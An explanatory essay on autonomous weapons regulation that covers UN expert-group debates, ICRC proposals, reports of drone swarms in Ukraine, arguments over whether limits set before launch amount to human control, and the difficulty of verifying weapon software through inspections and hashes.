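The states in the expert group did not set a numerical threshold for how predictable and reliable a weapon had to be. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, Singapore says that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were still asking what level was required. Singapore supported a French and Australian proposal to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", but neither word would have set a level that testers could measure a weapon against.

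People are much harder to classify than trucks. A surrendering soldier may raise empty hands, wave a cloth or just stop moving, and a wounded soldier may also lie still. A farmer may carry a rifle for reasons unrelated to the war. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It therefore proposes a ban on weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording close to Amended Protocol II's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

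### Reports from Ukraine

Reports about autonomous swarms in Ukraine often leave unclear which decisions the drones made themselves. "Swarm" can mean many drones that each have a pilot, drones that share information, or drones that divide up targets among themselves. Video of an attack looks much the same in all three cases. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

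In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* article *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones at a time. This is evidence that armed drones coordinate with each other in combat, but the article relies largely on the company and its customers, who both have reasons to make the technology sound advanced. A person could still follow what each of three drones is doing, which would be impossible with a swarm of hundreds.

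Much of what people call autonomy may be guidance for the last part of a flight. A pilot picks a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone into it even if the enemy jams the radio. The pilot has chosen the target, so the main risk is that the software loses the vehicle and follows another one. A drone that searches an area for any vehicle of a certain type leaves the choice of target to its classifier. Al-Monitor (2026) uses the more cautious term "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" for systems in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Activists quoted by the Associated Press in November said some forces had deployed drones that can independently strike targets, but that their use was not yet widespread.

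### Whether limits set before launch are human control

A government can accept that people must control autonomous weapons and still deny that anyone has to watch them. Türkiye recorded such a view before the September report: references to control should not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Italy described the control in the final text as something people can exercise directly or indirectly. The full argument has four premises:

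1. A commander decides to attack a type of target within a set area and time, after judging that this would be lawful.
2. The limits confine the weapon to effects that the commander could foresee when making that judgement.
3. Neither the weapon nor its learning process can loosen the limits after launch.
4. Someone who foresees and intends the effects of a tool controls them, even without being able to call it back.

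If all four limits hold, the commander controls the attack even without a radio link. Much of this argument's appeal comes from a comparison with ordinary weapons. A gunner cannot call back an artillery shell, yet few people would say the shell is out of human control.

The judgement in the first premise can go out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses briefly to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. A shell lands within about a minute, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours. If the chance that civilians enter the area is 2 percent per hour, it rises to 38 percent over a 24-hour mission. A short time limit therefore makes it more likely that the commander's knowledge of the situation is still accurate when the weapon strikes.

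Critics also dispute the second premise, because the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The Associated Press reports that the ICRC contrasted such weapons with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable. A defender can reply that a gunner does not know exactly whom a shell will hit either. This reply is fair for a weapon that searches a small area for warships, since any warship it finds will be much like the ones the commander had in mind. It is weaker for a swarm in a town, where the drones also affect each other in ways that tests of single drones do not reveal.

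The chair of the expert group made a related distinction when he recorded how the group understood its description of autonomous weapons. Attackers may pick out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, or they may give the weapon a category and let it choose targets within it. According to the United Nations transcript, a system that chooses within a category still counts as autonomous. This does not settle whether the commander controls the system, but it shows that the governments distinguished choosing targets from choosing a description that targets must fit.

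Learning threatens the third premise most directly, and the September text apparently no longer protects it. A commander who authorises attacks on military trucks has authorised attacks on whatever the classifier labels as one at launch. If the classifier changes during the mission, the commander has not approved its new definition of a military truck.

Some opponents would reject the argument even if its first three premises held. They believe that a person must consider each decision to kill another person, and that writing a description hours earlier does not meet this requirement. On this view, better sensors or tighter limits would not help. Defenders can answer that armies already use shells and bombs to kill people whom nobody considered individually. But an opponent may see that as a reason to restrict those weapons too.

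The ICRC takes a middle position. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of targets and the area, duration, situations and scale of use, which it says keeps human operators in control. The ICRC and the defenders of the argument agree that prior limits can be part of human control, but disagree about how tight the limits must be and whether any are tight enough when the targets are people.

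The argument seems strongest for a defensive system that fires only at incoming missiles for a few minutes over open sea, because little can change in that time and few civilian objects look like a missile. The argument seems weakest for a swarm that searches a town for fighters over several days, because almost everything the commander considered may have changed before the last attack.

### Checking software that can change after inspection

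Even if governments agreed on limits, each would want to know whether the others kept them. Amended Protocol II has no international inspections. Its members report on their own compliance and consult each other about problems. But mines leave evidence. If deminers found 50 working mines four months after an army scattered 10,000, they would know the mines had failed the standard, which allows only ten.

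The owner of an autonomous weapon can remove its software limits without changing how it looks. Inspectors might find that a drone cannot leave its permitted area or attack more than once, but the next day its owner can install a version without these limits in a few minutes.

Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software. At the next visit, they would compute the hash again and compare the two. They could do this without reading the software, which states guard closely. Türkiye stated before the September report that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. A matching hash shows only that the software is the same, so inspectors would first have to test what the software does. They would also need a reliable way to read the drone's memory, because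 altered software could be written to report the expected hash.

Random checks can catch a state that has already altered some of its weapons. If it has altered 50 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors who check 57 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. But a state can keep the altered software on a server until war begins. All 1,000 drones will pass every inspection before then, and the inspectors will probably have left the country by the time the state removes the limits.

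Hardware limits are easier to verify than software limits because changing them takes longer and is more visible. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second with a battery that lasts 20 minutes cannot travel more than 24 kilometres in still air, whatever its software does. An inspector can weigh the battery, and an army would have to rebuild every drone to fit larger ones. Designers could also store the limits on a chip that nobody can rewrite, so changing them means replacing the chip. However, an army at war wants to update its drones quickly when the enemy finds a new way to jam them, so it will resist any design that makes changes slow.

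Investigators could also check attacks afterwards. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for ICRAC, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose that states record each attack, including evidence that a person controlled it. The state would keep the record secret but give a treaty organisation its hash. If someone later questioned the attack, the state could open the record, and the hash would show whether anyone had altered it since the hash was submitted.

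Such a record can show that an operator approved an attack, or which limits were in force at launch. But it depends on the state recording every attack, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it has not transmitted. An outside observer who sees only the explosion cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A state that keeps to its limits can therefore do little to prove this to an enemy, which may drop its own limits out of suspicion.

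The governments have so far considered much weaker measures. The December draft asked states to investigate incidents themselves and invited them to share how they conduct legal reviews, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. In September, the United States proposed that states build confidence through voluntary exchanges about how they apply the law to these weapons. States could learn from each other, but exchanging written practices would not reveal what software a drone is running.
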